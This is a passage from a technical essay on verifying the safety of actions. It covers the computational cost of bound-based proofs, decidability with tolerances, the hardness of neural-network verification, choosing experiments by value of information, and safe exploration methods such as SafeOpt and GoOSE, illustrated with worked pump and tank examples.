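The constant for the sharp peak is the number of cells in a shell, which grows exponentially with the number of quantities. With ten quantities, halving a cell along every side creates 1,024 pieces. Shrinking the cells from a width of 1 to less than 0.01 takes seven such steps, so even a proof that splits only one cell per step computes more than 7,000 bounds.

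Constants also change the number of evaluations in the flat case. A cell that reaches 0.01 on either side of its centre is 0.02 wide, so the exact minimum is 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷ evaluations. At a billion evaluations per second, a computer would need about three years for these and ten seconds for the smooth peak's 10¹⁰.

Dividing the margin by ten multiplies the refinement needed by 10¹⁰ for the flat function and by 100,000 for the smooth peak, but adds only a few shells for the sharp peak. The original tank behaves like the sharp peak because its level rises steadily towards s = 1, so reducing its margin from 1 centimetre to 0.25 added only two cells.

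### The cluster problem

In optimisation, the large number of cells around a smooth peak is called the cluster problem, or cluster effect. Du and Kearfott first studied it, according to Puranik and Sahinidis. Near the peak, f is almost level, and a bound that allows for a rise at the rate L can discard only tiny cells, so the search keeps splitting the same neighbourhood.

The remedy is a bound whose error shrinks faster than the cell. *Quasi Branch and Bound for Smooth Global Optimization* (Dym, 2020) explains this with the convergence order. A bound has order α if its error in a cell of radius r is at most a constant times rᵅ. The Lipschitz bound has order 1, because halving the radius halves the error.

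A second-order bound uses the slope of f at the cell's centre and a limit K on how quickly the slope can change. It is the highest value of a tilted plane over the cell, plus (K/2) × r². Halving the cell now divides the error by four. A cell can therefore have a radius of about √((T − f(x))/K), and the cost becomes

number of cells ∝ ∫ (K / (T − f(x)))^(d/2) dx.

In the example with ten quantities and K = 1, the cells near a smooth peak are now about √0.01 = 0.1 wide, which is as wide as the neighbourhood they have to fill. The number of cells now grows only with the logarithm of 1/margin, as with the sharp peak, rather than with a power of it. For the flat function, second-order bounds reduce the number of cells from 10²⁰ to 10¹⁰, but all 10¹⁰ are still necessary.

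Dym and Kovalsky (2019), in *Linearly Converging Quasi Branch and Bound Algorithms for Global Rigid Registration*, compared Lipschitz and second-order bounds for finding the rotation and shift that best align two shapes, a problem with six unknowns in three dimensions. They proved that with Lipschitz bounds, the number of evaluations needed for accuracy ε lies between multiples of ε⁻³ and ε⁻⁶. For ε = 0.01, that means between 10⁶ and 10¹², leaving out constants. With second-order bounds, the number grows in proportion to log(1/ε), provided there are finitely many best alignments and the error curves upward in every direction around each.

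Their method doesn't need to calculate slopes, because the slope is zero at a highest point inside the region. If a cell contains that point, the maximum exceeds the value at the cell's centre by at most (K/2) × r². The formula can be too low for other cells, so it isn't a sound bound on them. But if every cell passes the test, so does the cell with the highest point, where the formula is correct, and the maximum is therefore within the limit. Dym found that methods of this kind could be two to seven times faster than one using slopes, and he adapted them to cases where the maximum lies on the edge of the region.

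Second-order bounds work best when the peak is well conditioned, meaning that f curves about equally strongly in all directions. If the curvature is 100 times weaker in five of the ten directions, the neighbourhood of the peak is ten times longer in each of those five. The cells can't grow with it, because K has to allow for the strongest curvature, so the proof needs 10⁵ times as many cells. Dym notes that for third-order methods the amount of computation at very high accuracy doesn't depend on the conditioning. Such methods are less common and require information about how quickly the curvature can change.

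Networks built from ReLUs have kinks, where the slope jumps, so no finite K exists for them. Their maxima tend to be sharp or flat instead of rounded. Linear bounds have a first-order error in any cell that a kink runs through.

### When there is no margin

With a limit of exactly 80 centimetres, halving the pressure range never finishes. The integral shows that the same happens for every function when T = f* and the bounds are first-order. Then f(x) is below the limit by at most L times the distance from x to the highest point. So the integrand is at least one over that distance to the power d, and its integral around the highest point is infinite.

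Some methods avoid this. Very close to a well-conditioned peak, a smooth function has no other local maxima, so an ordinary optimisation routine can find the exact highest value in the cell. Dym describes an established algorithm, αBB, that uses this to reach the exact optimum in a finite number of steps, assuming it solves each smaller problem exactly.

For richer models, no algorithm can decide every case. Questions about real numbers are undecidable when the formulas may contain sine alongside addition and multiplication and the numbers may be arbitrarily large. Many physical models contain sines, and many contain differential equations. If the formulas may contain any function that a computer can approximate as closely as required, the questions remain undecidable even over bounded ranges.

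Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *Delta-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, found a way around this by allowing a small tolerance δ, which the user chooses. Applied to safety, their procedure gives one of two answers: harm is impossible, or harm would be possible if the quantities in the formulas shifted by at most δ. For a simple limit on f, the answers work out as follows:

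| True situation | Answer |
|---|---|
| Unsafe | Harm possible within δ |
| Safe, margin smaller than δ | Either answer |
| Safe, margin larger than δ | Harm impossible |

A check that rejects an action whenever the answer is "harm possible within δ" never passes an unsafe action, and it passes every action that is safe by a margin larger than δ. It always finishes, though it may reject a tank with a limit of exactly 80 centimetres.

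The proof that this works uses a uniform grid. The procedure calculates a distance within which every function in the formulas changes by less than δ/4, places a grid with that spacing over the whole region, and evaluates the functions at each grid point. With ten quantities, L = 1 and δ = 0.01, the grid has more than 400¹⁰, or about 10²⁶, points. The tolerance therefore makes the question decidable, but deciding it can still take an impractical amount of computation. Practical solvers narrow the ranges of the variables and split them only as needed, and Gao and colleagues give the conditions under which one family of such solvers keeps the same guarantee.

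They also show how hard the problem is in the worst case. With exponentials and sines, it is NP-complete, like many scheduling and logic puzzles. With differential equations, it is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder. The companion paper *Delta-Decidability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) extends the method to questions that alternate between "for all" and "there exists", such as whether some setting of a valve is safe at every pressure. The quantities have to stay within bounded ranges. Without those bounds or the tolerance, the general problem is undecidable.

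Gao and colleagues argue that little is lost by allowing the tolerance, because if a system would become unsafe under a tiny disturbance, "it can hardly be regarded as safe in practice". This is convincing when the numbers in the model are rough estimates, but less so when the limit already includes a generous allowance, because the tolerance then adds a second allowance.

Franek, Ratschan and Zgliczynski (2013), in *Quasi-decidability of a Fragment of the First-order Theory of Real Numbers*, call a problem quasi-decidable if an algorithm always gives the right answer when it stops, and always stops when small disturbances would not change the answer. This approach doesn't require choosing a tolerance, but the algorithm may run forever when the margin is zero. While it runs, an observer can't tell a zero margin from a very small one.

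Ratschan proved in 2014 that safety verification is quasi-decidable for nonlinear hybrid systems, which combine continuous physics with sudden switches, such as a tank whose pump turns on and off. *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (2026) gives a proof method that covers every robust case of whether a hybrid system can reach a given goal. *Differential Equations as Fixpoints and Games* (2025) shows that a search for proofs decides robust safety and reachability questions for systems that follow differential equations. Without robustness, many such questions have no procedure that is guaranteed even to confirm every true answer eventually.

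### Hard cases for neural networks

Splitting neurons eventually settles any question about a ReLU network, even without a margin, but deciding whether any input breaks the limit is NP-complete. Checking a proposed violation is quick, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Proving that no violation exists is just as hard for an exact method. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that verification is this hard even for a network with one hidden layer and one output. Earlier proofs needed many layers or many outputs.

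These results let the number of inputs grow with the problem, but networks with few inputs are easier to verify, within limits. Each neuron in a single hidden layer cuts the input space in two along a flat boundary. A layer of 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off, but with five inputs it cuts the space into at most about 20 billion pieces. A verifier can go through all the pieces and solve each one exactly. With ten inputs, there can be more than 10¹⁸ pieces.

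Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that going through the pieces is close to the best possible strategy in the worst case. For n neurons, d inputs and a fixed number of layers, the running time must grow like n raised to a power proportional to d. The proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponential time. The number of inputs is in the exponent, as it is in the cost integral.

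One might still hope that the hard networks are freaks that depend on weights lining up perfectly, so that a clear margin or a little random noise would make them easy. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that this isn't true in general. He starts from logic puzzles made of m clauses, each a statement such as "A or B or not C". The task is to choose true or false for every letter so that all clauses hold. He translates each puzzle into a network with one input per letter and four ReLUs per clause, whose highest output is exactly

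(m − the smallest possible number of broken clauses) / 3.

It was already known to be NP-hard to distinguish puzzles with a perfect solution from puzzles in which every attempt breaks at least a tenth of the clauses. With 6,000 clauses, the network's highest output is 2,000 for the first kind of puzzle and at most 1,800 for the second. A limit of 1,900 therefore leaves a margin of at least 100 on each side, and the margin grows in proportion to the size of the puzzle.

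Soltanalian then adds random noise to every weight, with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 for weights between −1 and 1. The total effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but the probability that it exceeds the margin and changes the verdict is at most e^(−m/8). An exact verifier that was fast on average over the noise, for every starting network, would therefore also solve the original puzzles quickly, which almost nobody believes is possible.

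Soltanalian's result is consistent with the cost integral, because the number of inputs grows with the puzzle, and in the integral even a wide margin can't make up for a large d. The result rules out a guarantee for all networks, so we can't guarantee that a safety check will quickly reach an exact verdict on every action with a comfortable margin. Soltanalian doesn't claim that trained networks usually resemble these puzzles, or that noise can never help a particular verifier.

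## Choosing experiments by value of information

If the tank's limit is 75 centimetres, no calculation can show that the pump is safe to run, because the world model allows a level of 80. That would require learning more about the tank. Experiments take time and money, and many would not change the verdict. Decision theory provides a way to estimate an experiment's value before running it.

### What information is worth

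The value of information from an experiment is the expected payoff of deciding after seeing its result, minus the expected payoff of the best decision available now. To calculate the first payoff, we find the expected payoff of the best decision after each possible result and average these, weighting each by the probability of its result.

This amount is called the value of perfect information if the experiment would reveal the unknown quantity exactly, and the value of sample information if it would give only a noisy or partial reading. A noisy reading is never worth more than an exact one, so an experiment that costs more than the value of perfect information can be ruled out without studying its noise.

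Raiffa and Schlaifer developed such methods for business decisions in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). Ronald Howard's "Information Value Theory" followed in 1966, and *Readings on Decision Analysis* (1983) reprints it. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes two measures, the increase in expected utility and the highest price a decision maker should pay for the information. The two measures are equal for someone who cares only about the average amount of money, which the examples below assume.

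Information has no value if no possible result would change the decision. Conversely, a theorem in the lecture notes *Sequential Decisions* shows that postponing a decision is strictly better than making it now if an experiment might change it and neither the experiment nor the delay causes any loss.

A safety check has only two decisions, pass and refuse. Suppose it currently refuses an action that would bring a benefit V. Refusing brings nothing, so an experiment pays off only if its result lowers the bound far enough for the action to pass:

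value of the experiment = V × (probability that the result turns the refusal into a pass).

The experiment is worth running if this value exceeds its cost. Harm doesn't appear in the formula because the limit already restricts it. An experiment that greatly tightens the bound is still worth nothing if the bound would stay above the limit whatever the result.

### A blocked drain and a faulty gauge

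If nobody can measure the pressure in the tank with the 85-centimetre limit, the check has to allow for a level of 80 centimetres. Debris in the drain may also raise the final level by 10b centimetres, where b lies between 0 and 1, and the gauge may have read the starting level too low by c centimetres, where c lies between 0 and 0.4. The worst case is then 80 + 10 + 0.4 = 90.4 centimetres, so the check does not allow the pump to run.

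Running the pump is worth $1,000, and engineers can measure b or c exactly for $100 each. They consider all values of b equally likely, and the same goes for c.

If they measure b, the check must still allow for 0.4 centimetres from the gauge. The action passes if 10b + 0.4 is at most 5, so b must be at most 0.46. The probability of that is 46 percent, and the measurement is worth $460.

If they measure only c, the drain may still add 10 centimetres. The worst case stays at 90 even with a perfect gauge, so the measurement is worth nothing.

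If the plan is to measure both b and c, the action passes when 10b + c is at most 5, which has a 48 percent probability. Adding c therefore raises the plan's value by only $20 but costs $100.

But suppose they measure b first and find that it is 0.47. The level is then at most 84.7 + c, and the action passes if c is at most 0.3. The probability of that is 75 percent, so measuring the gauge is now worth $750.

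| Plan | Chance of a pass | Value | Average cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure c only | 0% | $0 | $100 | −$100 |
| Measure b only | 46% | $460 | $100 | $360 |
| Measure both | 48% | $480 | $200 | $280 |
| Measure b, then c only if it is worth more than $100 | 48% | $480 | $104 | $376 |

The best plan is to measure the gauge only if b turns out to be between 0.46 and 0.496, which happens less than 4 percent of the time. If b is lower, the action has already passed, and if b is higher, a pass is too unlikely to justify spending another $100.

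A less precise instrument makes the measurement less valuable. If the reading of b can be off by up to 0.05 in either direction, the check has to add 0.05 to it, so the action passes only if the reading is at most 0.41. If all errors in that range are equally likely, the measurement is worth $410 instead of $460.

Scoring measurements one at a time can also undervalue them. Suppose the gauge is fine, but there are two drains, and a blockage in either could add up to 10 centimetres. Measuring only one drain never leads to a pass, because the other might still add 10, so each measurement is worth nothing by itself. Measuring both leads to a pass if the two blockages together add at most 5 centimetres, which has a probability of 12.5 percent, so the pair is worth $125. If each measurement costs $50, the engineers should plan to measure both, but they would measure neither if they considered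 only one measurement at a time.

### Beliefs choose the experiment, the bound grants the pass

The engineers' belief that all values of b are equally likely is a prior, a set of probabilities assigned before seeing the evidence. They use the prior to choose which measurement to make, but not to reach the verdict, which depends only on the measured value of b and the worst case for everything else.

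A bad prior therefore costs money but doesn't make the check pass an unsafe action. If the drain is almost always badly blocked, the engineers pay $100 to learn that b is 0.9, and the check rejects the action as before. Suppose instead that they pass the action based on the prior, because in their experience b is below 0.3 in 99 cases out of 100. If that experience comes from a different kind of tank, the pump may run with the drain fully blocked, and the water may reach 90 centimetres.

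Some methods use a prior for both purposes. *Automated Experiment Design for Data-Efficient Verification of Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Polgreen, Wijesuriya and colleagues, 2017) studies systems whose transition probabilities depend on unknown parameters. The method first calculates the feasible set, which contains all parameter values for which the system has the required property. In the test model, the property holds if the parameter lies between 0.369 and 0.75. The method then starts with a uniform prior, updates it after each batch of trial runs, and reports the probability that the parameter is in the feasible set.

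Before each batch, they predict how far each way of running the system would move this probability from one half, and choose the way that moves it furthest. This is close to choosing by value of information, since only data that help to settle the verdict count. This method gave more accurate answers than choosing at random, except when the true parameter was close to the edge of the feasible set. When the parameter is exactly 0.369, about half of the probability stays on each side of the edge however much data arrives.

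The reported probability still depends on the prior, although the data gradually outweigh it. A safety check that used this probability to approve actions would need a defensible prior. Without one, it can still use the same rule to choose experiments, but base the verdict on a bound that holds for every parameter value, apart from a stated chance that the data are unrepresentative.

### Sampling near a threshold

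When measurements are noisy, the number needed to settle a question depends on how close the true value is to the limit. The average of n independent readings with a standard deviation of 1 is typically off by about 1/√n. To tell which side of the limit the true value is on, this error has to be smaller than the gap between the true value and the limit, so n has to be at least about 1/gap².

Suppose a plant has 100 valves, and each valve's leak rate has to be below a limit. The gap between the leak rate and the limit is 0.3 for 99 of the valves and 0.01 for the last one. Each of the 99 needs about 11 readings and the last needs 10,000, for a total of about 11,100. Measuring every valve as precisely as the last one would take 1,000,000 readings.

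| Gaps of the 100 valves | Targeted readings | Uniform precision |
|---|---|---|
| 99 at 0.3, one at 0.01 | 11,100 | 1,000,000 |
| 50 at 0.3, 50 at 0.01 | about 500,600 | 1,000,000 |
| All at 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The last row is the statistical version of the flat tank. Every valve is close to its limit, so targeting saves nothing.

Nobody knows the gaps in advance, so a practical method has to estimate them. It takes some readings of every valve, sets aside those whose confidence interval lies entirely above or below the limit, and continues measuring the others. Keeping the overall risk of error low multiplies the number of readings by a factor that grows slowly with the number of valves.

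Statisticians call this the thresholding bandit problem, after the "arms" of slot machines with unknown average payouts. *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem* (2016) covers the version with a fixed number of readings, where the aim is to minimize the chance of error in sorting the arms into those above and below a threshold. It gives an algorithm and a matching lower bound, which shows that no other method can do substantially better.

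Level-set estimation extends the problem to a function over a continuous region, such as the temperature at every point of a furnace wall. It aims to divide the region into points where the function is above a threshold and points where it is below. *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) uses a statistical model of the function to estimate each point's probability of being above the threshold and its probability of being below. The method then samples where the two probabilities are closest.

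*Ask to Learn* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar rule for sequences of decisions. In one of its motivating cases, a hospital has a fixed set of patient records and wants a treatment policy whose results are within ε of the best possible. It can also query an outside simulator. For each query, the hospital chooses a patient's condition and the stage of treatment, a model of physicians' decisions picks the treatment, and the simulator returns the outcome.

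To certify a policy, the learner has to show that no rival beats it by more than ε. The data needed for each comparison grow with the variance divided by the square of the margin, where the margin is ε minus the rival's lead. Querying an uncertain state may not help, because the remaining comparisons may not depend on it. In each round, the algorithm uses new data to drop policies that have clearly fallen behind, then directs the next queries to the comparisons that are still hard to settle. In three synthetic environments and a partly synthetic drug-response problem, it certified a policy with 3 to 22 times fewer queries than methods that spread queries evenly or by how well the existing data covered each state.

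Further queries can also be useless. If the physician model never chooses a certain treatment in a certain condition, the simulator will never show what that treatment does there, and the hospital's records are the only evidence. Zhang and colleagues call this barrier the certification limit. Before each round, their algorithm calculates how much uncertainty would remain after unlimited queries. If too much would remain, it stops and returns a policy with a weaker guarantee. The same calculation makes sense for any safety check, since more sampling can't help if even unlimited data would leave the verdict uncertain.

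### Which measurement moves the bound

A single verdict can depend on hundreds of uncertain probabilities. In *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains* (2023), Badings, Junges and colleagues calculate which one to sample next. In their example, a vehicle has to collect a package and deliver it to a warehouse along a fixed route. The route crosses several types of terrain, each with an unknown probability that the vehicle slips and fails to move. The true slip probabilities give an average trip of 21.62 steps, while estimates from a few dozen trials give 25.51.

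The table shows two sensitivities for each terrain. The first is how fast the estimated travel time rises with the slip probability, and the second is how much one more trial is expected to change the upper bound on travel time.

| Terrain | Trials so far | Estimated slip probability | Sensitivity of travel time | Change in bound per extra trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.50 | 16.00 | −2.74 |
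| 2 | 36 | 0.42 | 2.93 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | 0.53 | 22.96 | −0.07 |
| 5 | 22 | 0.41 | 8.59 | −0.16 |

Terrain 1 is the best choice for the next trial, even though travel time depends most on terrain 4. Terrain 1 has had only 12 trials and terrain 4 has had 60. The width of a confidence interval shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so one more trial on terrain 1 narrows its interval about 11 times as much as one more trial on terrain 4 would narrow terrain 4's. Terrain 3 has the highest estimated slip probability, but the route never crosses it, so further trials there have no value.

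Finding the parameter with the greatest effect on the bound takes little computation compared with calculating the bound itself. On one model with 20,000 states and 1,000 parameters, calculating the bound took 340 seconds, and finding that parameter took another 3.5 seconds.

Badings and colleagues then used the method to learn two models from scratch, a terrain model with 100 terrain types and a drone model with 1,053 parameters. They compared it with sampling evenly, sampling the widest interval, and sampling by interval width times expected visits, as in the pump example with surges and steady flow. Their method lowered the upper bound towards the true value fastest on both models.

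These upper bounds are useful for choosing samples but aren't a joint guarantee, because each parameter had its own 90 percent confidence interval. With 100 parameters, about ten intervals could be wrong on average, although the formula is conservative and the real number is probably lower. The method also seeks the tightest bound rather than a verdict, so it would keep sampling even if the bound could never meet the limit.

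### Exploring how a machine moves

A traditional way to control an unfamiliar machine is to estimate all of its dynamics and then design the controller. *Task-Optimal Exploration in Linear Dynamical Systems* (2021) argues that this can waste effort, because a given task requires more accurate estimates of some parts of the dynamics than of others. Its analysis uses the Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine each parameter and combination of parameters. For a range of tasks, the best exploration maximizes a weighted sum of the matrix's entries, with weights set by the task.

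*Optimal Exploration for Model-Based RL in Nonlinear Systems* (2023) extends this idea to nonlinear systems. In one example, the dynamics have 12 unknown parameters, and the last nine are irrelevant to controlling the system well. A method that tries to estimate all 12 equally accurately spends much of its effort on those nine, so it learns the third parameter, which matters, more slowly. Random inputs would eventually reveal every parameter of a linear system, but they may never drive a nonlinear one to the states where a parameter has an effect.

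A controller also needs a rule for when to stop exploring. In *Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks* (2026), the controller calculates its operating cost under both optimistic and pessimistic assumptions about what is uncertain. While the two costs differ by more than a set threshold, it explores conditions around the best operating region, keeping to the pessimistic safety constraints. Otherwise it operates normally, and it resumes exploring if the difference exceeds the threshold again. The difference is a rough upper limit on what better knowledge could save, so the threshold serves the same purpose as the $100 price of a measurement.

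These methods aim for good performance and can accept a small chance of choosing a slightly worse controller. *Task-Optimal Exploration in Linear Dynamical Systems* shows that, for its problems, the best final step is to treat the estimates as exact. A safety check can't do that, because an estimate that is slightly too low could let an unsafe action pass. It can explore in the same way, but it must base its verdict on the full range of dynamics that the data allow.

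### Getting more from the same data

A robust Markov model gives every transition a set of possible probabilities, like the interval models for pumps and queues, and these sets can come from data. The tool *DARSY* (2026) builds such a model from a simulator's output when the system's equations are unknown. It returns a policy with a certified lower bound on the probability that the system meets its specification.

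The bound's tightness depends on both the amount of data and how the learner uses it. The standard method learns a separate interval for each transition, even when the same unknown quantity determines many of them. This loses the links between transitions, just as the crude calculation for the tank lost the link between inflow and outflow.

Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, keep the links between transition probabilities that depend on the same parameters. In their example, a Mars rover receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. The probability that a command arrives is a weighted average of the channels' reliabilities, θ₁ and θ₂. Engineers know the weights, which depend on the rover's position, but not the reliabilities.

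Suppose trials show that the probability is between 0.7 and 0.8 at position A, where the weights are equal, and between 0.8 and 0.9 at position B, where channel 1 has a weight of 0.9 and channel 2 has 0.1. There are no trials at position C, where B's weights are reversed, so the standard method has to allow any probability from 0 to 1 there. But the probability at C, 0.1θ₁ + 0.9θ₂, is always twice the value at A minus the value at B, so the check can bound it between 2 × 0.7 − 0.9 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.8.

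The links also reduce the number of intervals, so each one needs fewer samples. To be 99.9 percent confident that all the intervals are right, a learner divides the remaining 0.1 percent among them. The largest rover model in the tests has 9.6 million transitions but only 1,543 different formulas for their probabilities. With Hoeffding's inequality, a common way to compute such intervals, the number of samples needed for a given width is proportional to ln(2/γ), where γ is each interval's share of the 0.1 percent. This factor is 7.6 for one interval, 14.9 for 1,543 and 23.7 for 9.6 million. Transitions with the same formula can also pool their samples, which can reduce the number needed much more.

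Finding the exact worst case over all the linked probabilities is NP-hard in general, so Schnitzer and colleagues use simplified models that let the worst-case reliabilities vary by state and action. This keeps the bound sound but brings back some approximation error. On six families of test models, with 100,000 sampled runs each, the bounds were still substantially tighter than those from separate intervals with pooled samples. If no values of the shared parameters fit all the intervals, that is evidence against the model, because a correct model produces such a conflict with probability at most 0.1 percent.

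*Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) uses a factored model, in which several variables describe each state and each variable depends on only a few of the others. The learner can therefore estimate many small tables instead of one huge one, and it reaches the same guarantee from fewer sampled runs than it would without that structure. The number of runs also depends on how the variables' ranges are combined. In one test, a simple method needed 100,000 runs, while a tighter one needed 60,000 for the same guarantee.

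### Trials without a failure

Some harms are so rare that a feasible number of trials will probably not show one. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below p, we need enough failure-free trials to bring this chance down to 5 percent. That takes about 3/p trials, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

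| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

The number of trials needed to distinguish a small failure rate p from a perfect record is proportional to 1/p, not 1/p², because the variance of each trial is only about p. Dividing that variance by the squared gap between the two rates, p², gives 1/p.

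A system can be much safer than the limit of 1 failure in 1,000 trials and still not pass. If its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, there is a 26 percent chance of at least one failure in 2,995 trials, and the engineers then need more trials to show that the rate is below the limit.

A world model that divides a failure into stages can reduce the number of trials needed to bound the failure's probability. If trials record only whether the whole system failed, the rule of three applies however the experiments are chosen. Suppose a tank can burst only if the flow surges, then a valve sticks during the surge, and then a relief pipe fails while the valve is stuck. If each stage has a probability below 1 in 100, given the ones before it, the tank bursts less than once in a million runs. Showing this takes 408 failure-free trials per stage, with the 5 percent error divided equally among the three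 stages, or 1,224 in total. If the trials recorded only whether the tank burst, about 3 million would be needed.

The saving holds only if engineers can produce a surge and a stuck valve on demand, under the same conditions as in real use, without bursting anything. The model also has to be right that a burst can't happen in any other way.

### Testing again until the action passes

Confidence statements usually assume that someone decided in advance how much data to collect. But an operator who loses $1,000 whenever the check refuses a run has a reason to test again. Suppose a noisy test of the drain has a 5 percent chance of wrongly showing that the pump is safe to run. If the operator repeats the test up to 20 times and stops at the first pass, the chance of a wrong pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent.

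Choosing experiments by value of information makes it easy to make this error by accident. The rule picks experiments because they might produce a pass, and testing stops when one does. The check is reliable only if its bounds remain valid when earlier results determine what to test and when to stop.

One remedy is to divide the permitted 5 percent error among the tests. With 20 planned tests, each gets 0.25 percent. If the number of tests isn't fixed in advance, test number k can get 5 percent × 6/(π²k²), because these shares add up to 5 percent over an infinite series. The first test then gets 3.04 percent and the twentieth only 0.0076 percent, so later tests need more data to reach a verdict.

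Another approach is to answer each question with data that had no part in choosing it. Zhang and colleagues divide part of the hospital's records into portions, one per round, and open each portion only in its own round. The algorithm uses that portion and new simulator queries to decide which policies to drop, then adds both to the older data it uses to plan the next queries.

Bounds can also stay valid no matter when testing stops. One way to build them is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the failure rate is at least p. After each trial without a failure, the money grows to (1 − q)/(1 − p) times its previous amount, and after each failure it shrinks to q/p times that amount, where q is a rate smaller than p. If the failure rate really is p or higher, these bets don't make money on average. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the probability of ever reaching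 $20 in such a game is at most 1 in 20. A tester can therefore conclude that the rate is below p as soon as the gambler has $20, with at most a 5 percent chance of error, even if the tester checks the total after every trial and chooses when to stop.

For a limit of 1 in 1,000 and q set at 1 in 10,000, the gambler reaches $20 after 3,327 trials without a failure, 11 percent more than the 2,995 that the rule of three requires. In return, the test can continue after a failure. One failure divides the gambler's money by ten and raises the total needed to about 5,900 trials.

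Methods that use earlier results to choose later samples need bounds of this kind. Schnitzer and colleagues prove their guarantee for a fixed set of independent samples. In a second set of experiments, they update the model as data arrive and use it to decide where to sample next. For a guarantee in that setting, the intervals have to hold at whatever sample sizes the process produces.

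## When the experiment itself could do harm

Engineers can inspect a drain or a gauge while the pump is off. But to learn how much a pipe vibrates at a certain pump speed, they may have to run the pump at or near that speed. If too much vibration could crack the pipe, a safety check won't allow the run without evidence that engineers can get only from the run. Doctors face the same problem with a new therapy that might hurt the patient.

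The usual way around this is to start from a safe setting and move away from it in small steps. Each step relies on similar settings having similar effects, so that a measurement at one setting bounds the harm that nearby settings could do.

### Growing a safe set

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) turned this idea into an algorithm called SafeOpt. The user supplies at least one setting known to be safe and a limit L on how fast the harm can change from one setting to the next. SafeOpt also uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a confidence interval for every setting. The intervals are narrow near settings already measured and wide far from them.

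In the original version, one quantity, such as a patient's comfort, measures both how good a setting is and whether it is safe. Reversing its sign turns it into a harm that has to stay within a limit. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Update the confidence intervals with the latest measurement. Keep only the overlap between the new interval and the old one, so that no interval ever widens.
2. Add a setting to the safe set if there is a setting x already in the set for which the upper bound on the harm at x, plus L times the distance between the two, is within the limit.
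3. Within the safe set, find the *expanders*, where a favourable result could prove new settings safe, and the settings that could still turn out to be the best.
4. Measure whichever of these has the widest interval.

Suppose the pump's speed dial runs from 0 to 16, and the vibration must not exceed 10 millimetres per second. Engineers know that speed 2 is safe and that the vibration changes by at most 2 per unit of speed. They don't know the actual vibration at each speed. It equals the speed plus 2 up to speed 9, where it peaks at 11 because the pipe resonates, and then falls by 1 per unit of speed. Speeds between 8 and 10 are therefore unsafe. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that readings are exact and that the engineers always test the highest speed they have proved safe.

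| Speed tested | Vibration | Proved safe up to speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 6.5 |
| 6.5 | 8.5 | 7.25 |
| 7.25 | 9.25 | 7.625 |

At speed 2, the vibration is 6 below the limit. With a slope of 2, the engineers can raise the speed by three units without exceeding the limit. Each test halves the remaining distance to speed 8, so they can get as close to the unsafe range as they like without entering it.

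Sui and colleagues proved that when readings are noisy, SafeOpt measures only safe settings, with a probability chosen in advance. After enough measurements, it also finds a setting whose value is within ε of the best it could safely have reached. The number of measurements in their guarantee grows with the size of the reachable region and with 1/ε².

The tests of SafeOpt used recorded data, including 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries, where a bad choice of electrodes can be painful. An ordinary optimiser soon chose unsafe electrode settings, while SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the reachable set. Tests on artificial functions also compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always picks the most promising setting among those proved safe. That rule sometimes got stuck, because enlarging the safe set can require measuring unpromising settings at its edge.

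### Exploring only where a proposal needs it

SafeOpt reduces uncertainty all along the edge of the safe set, including parts that are irrelevant to the user's goal. If the operator only wants to run the pump at speed 7, the tests at speeds 2, 5 and 6.5 are enough, and there is no need to find exactly where the vibration becomes unsafe.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, developed a goal-directed version called GoOSE. It can take proposals from any other algorithm, even one that ignores safety, and it compares each proposed decision with two sets. The *pessimistic* set contains decisions that are safe even if the harm is as high as the data allow. The *optimistic* set contains decisions that are safe if the harm is as low as the data allow. GoOSE allows a proposal in the pessimistic set and rules out one outside the optimistic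 set. For anything in between, it measures safe decisions that could help prove the proposal safe.

To choose those measurements, GoOSE ranks the unproved decisions, for example by the length of the shortest route from each one to the goal through the optimistic set. It then looks for the highest-ranked decisions that a single favourable measurement could prove safe. This is the value-of-information rule with the added condition that the experiment must already be safe. For a robot, GoOSE also requires a safe route to and from each location, so that the robot doesn't drive into a crater it can't leave.

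Turchetta and colleagues compared GoOSE with SMDP, a version of SafeOpt for moving robots that explores without a goal. In 800 artificial grid worlds, with 20 to 90 squares on each side, the robot had to find a safe path from a start to a target, and GoOSE needed 2.5 times fewer samples than SMDP. They then simulated a Mars rover on terrain maps from 16 sites, with four pairs of start and target on each. The rover could climb slopes of 30 degrees, and they set the safety limit at 25 degrees. The table gives the results for GoOSE and SEO, another method that takes the goal into account, as percentages of SMDP's.

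| Method | Samples to find the first path | Exploration cost | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoOSE | 30.0% | 12.7% | 37.8% |
| SEO | 38.4% | 0.7% | 518% |

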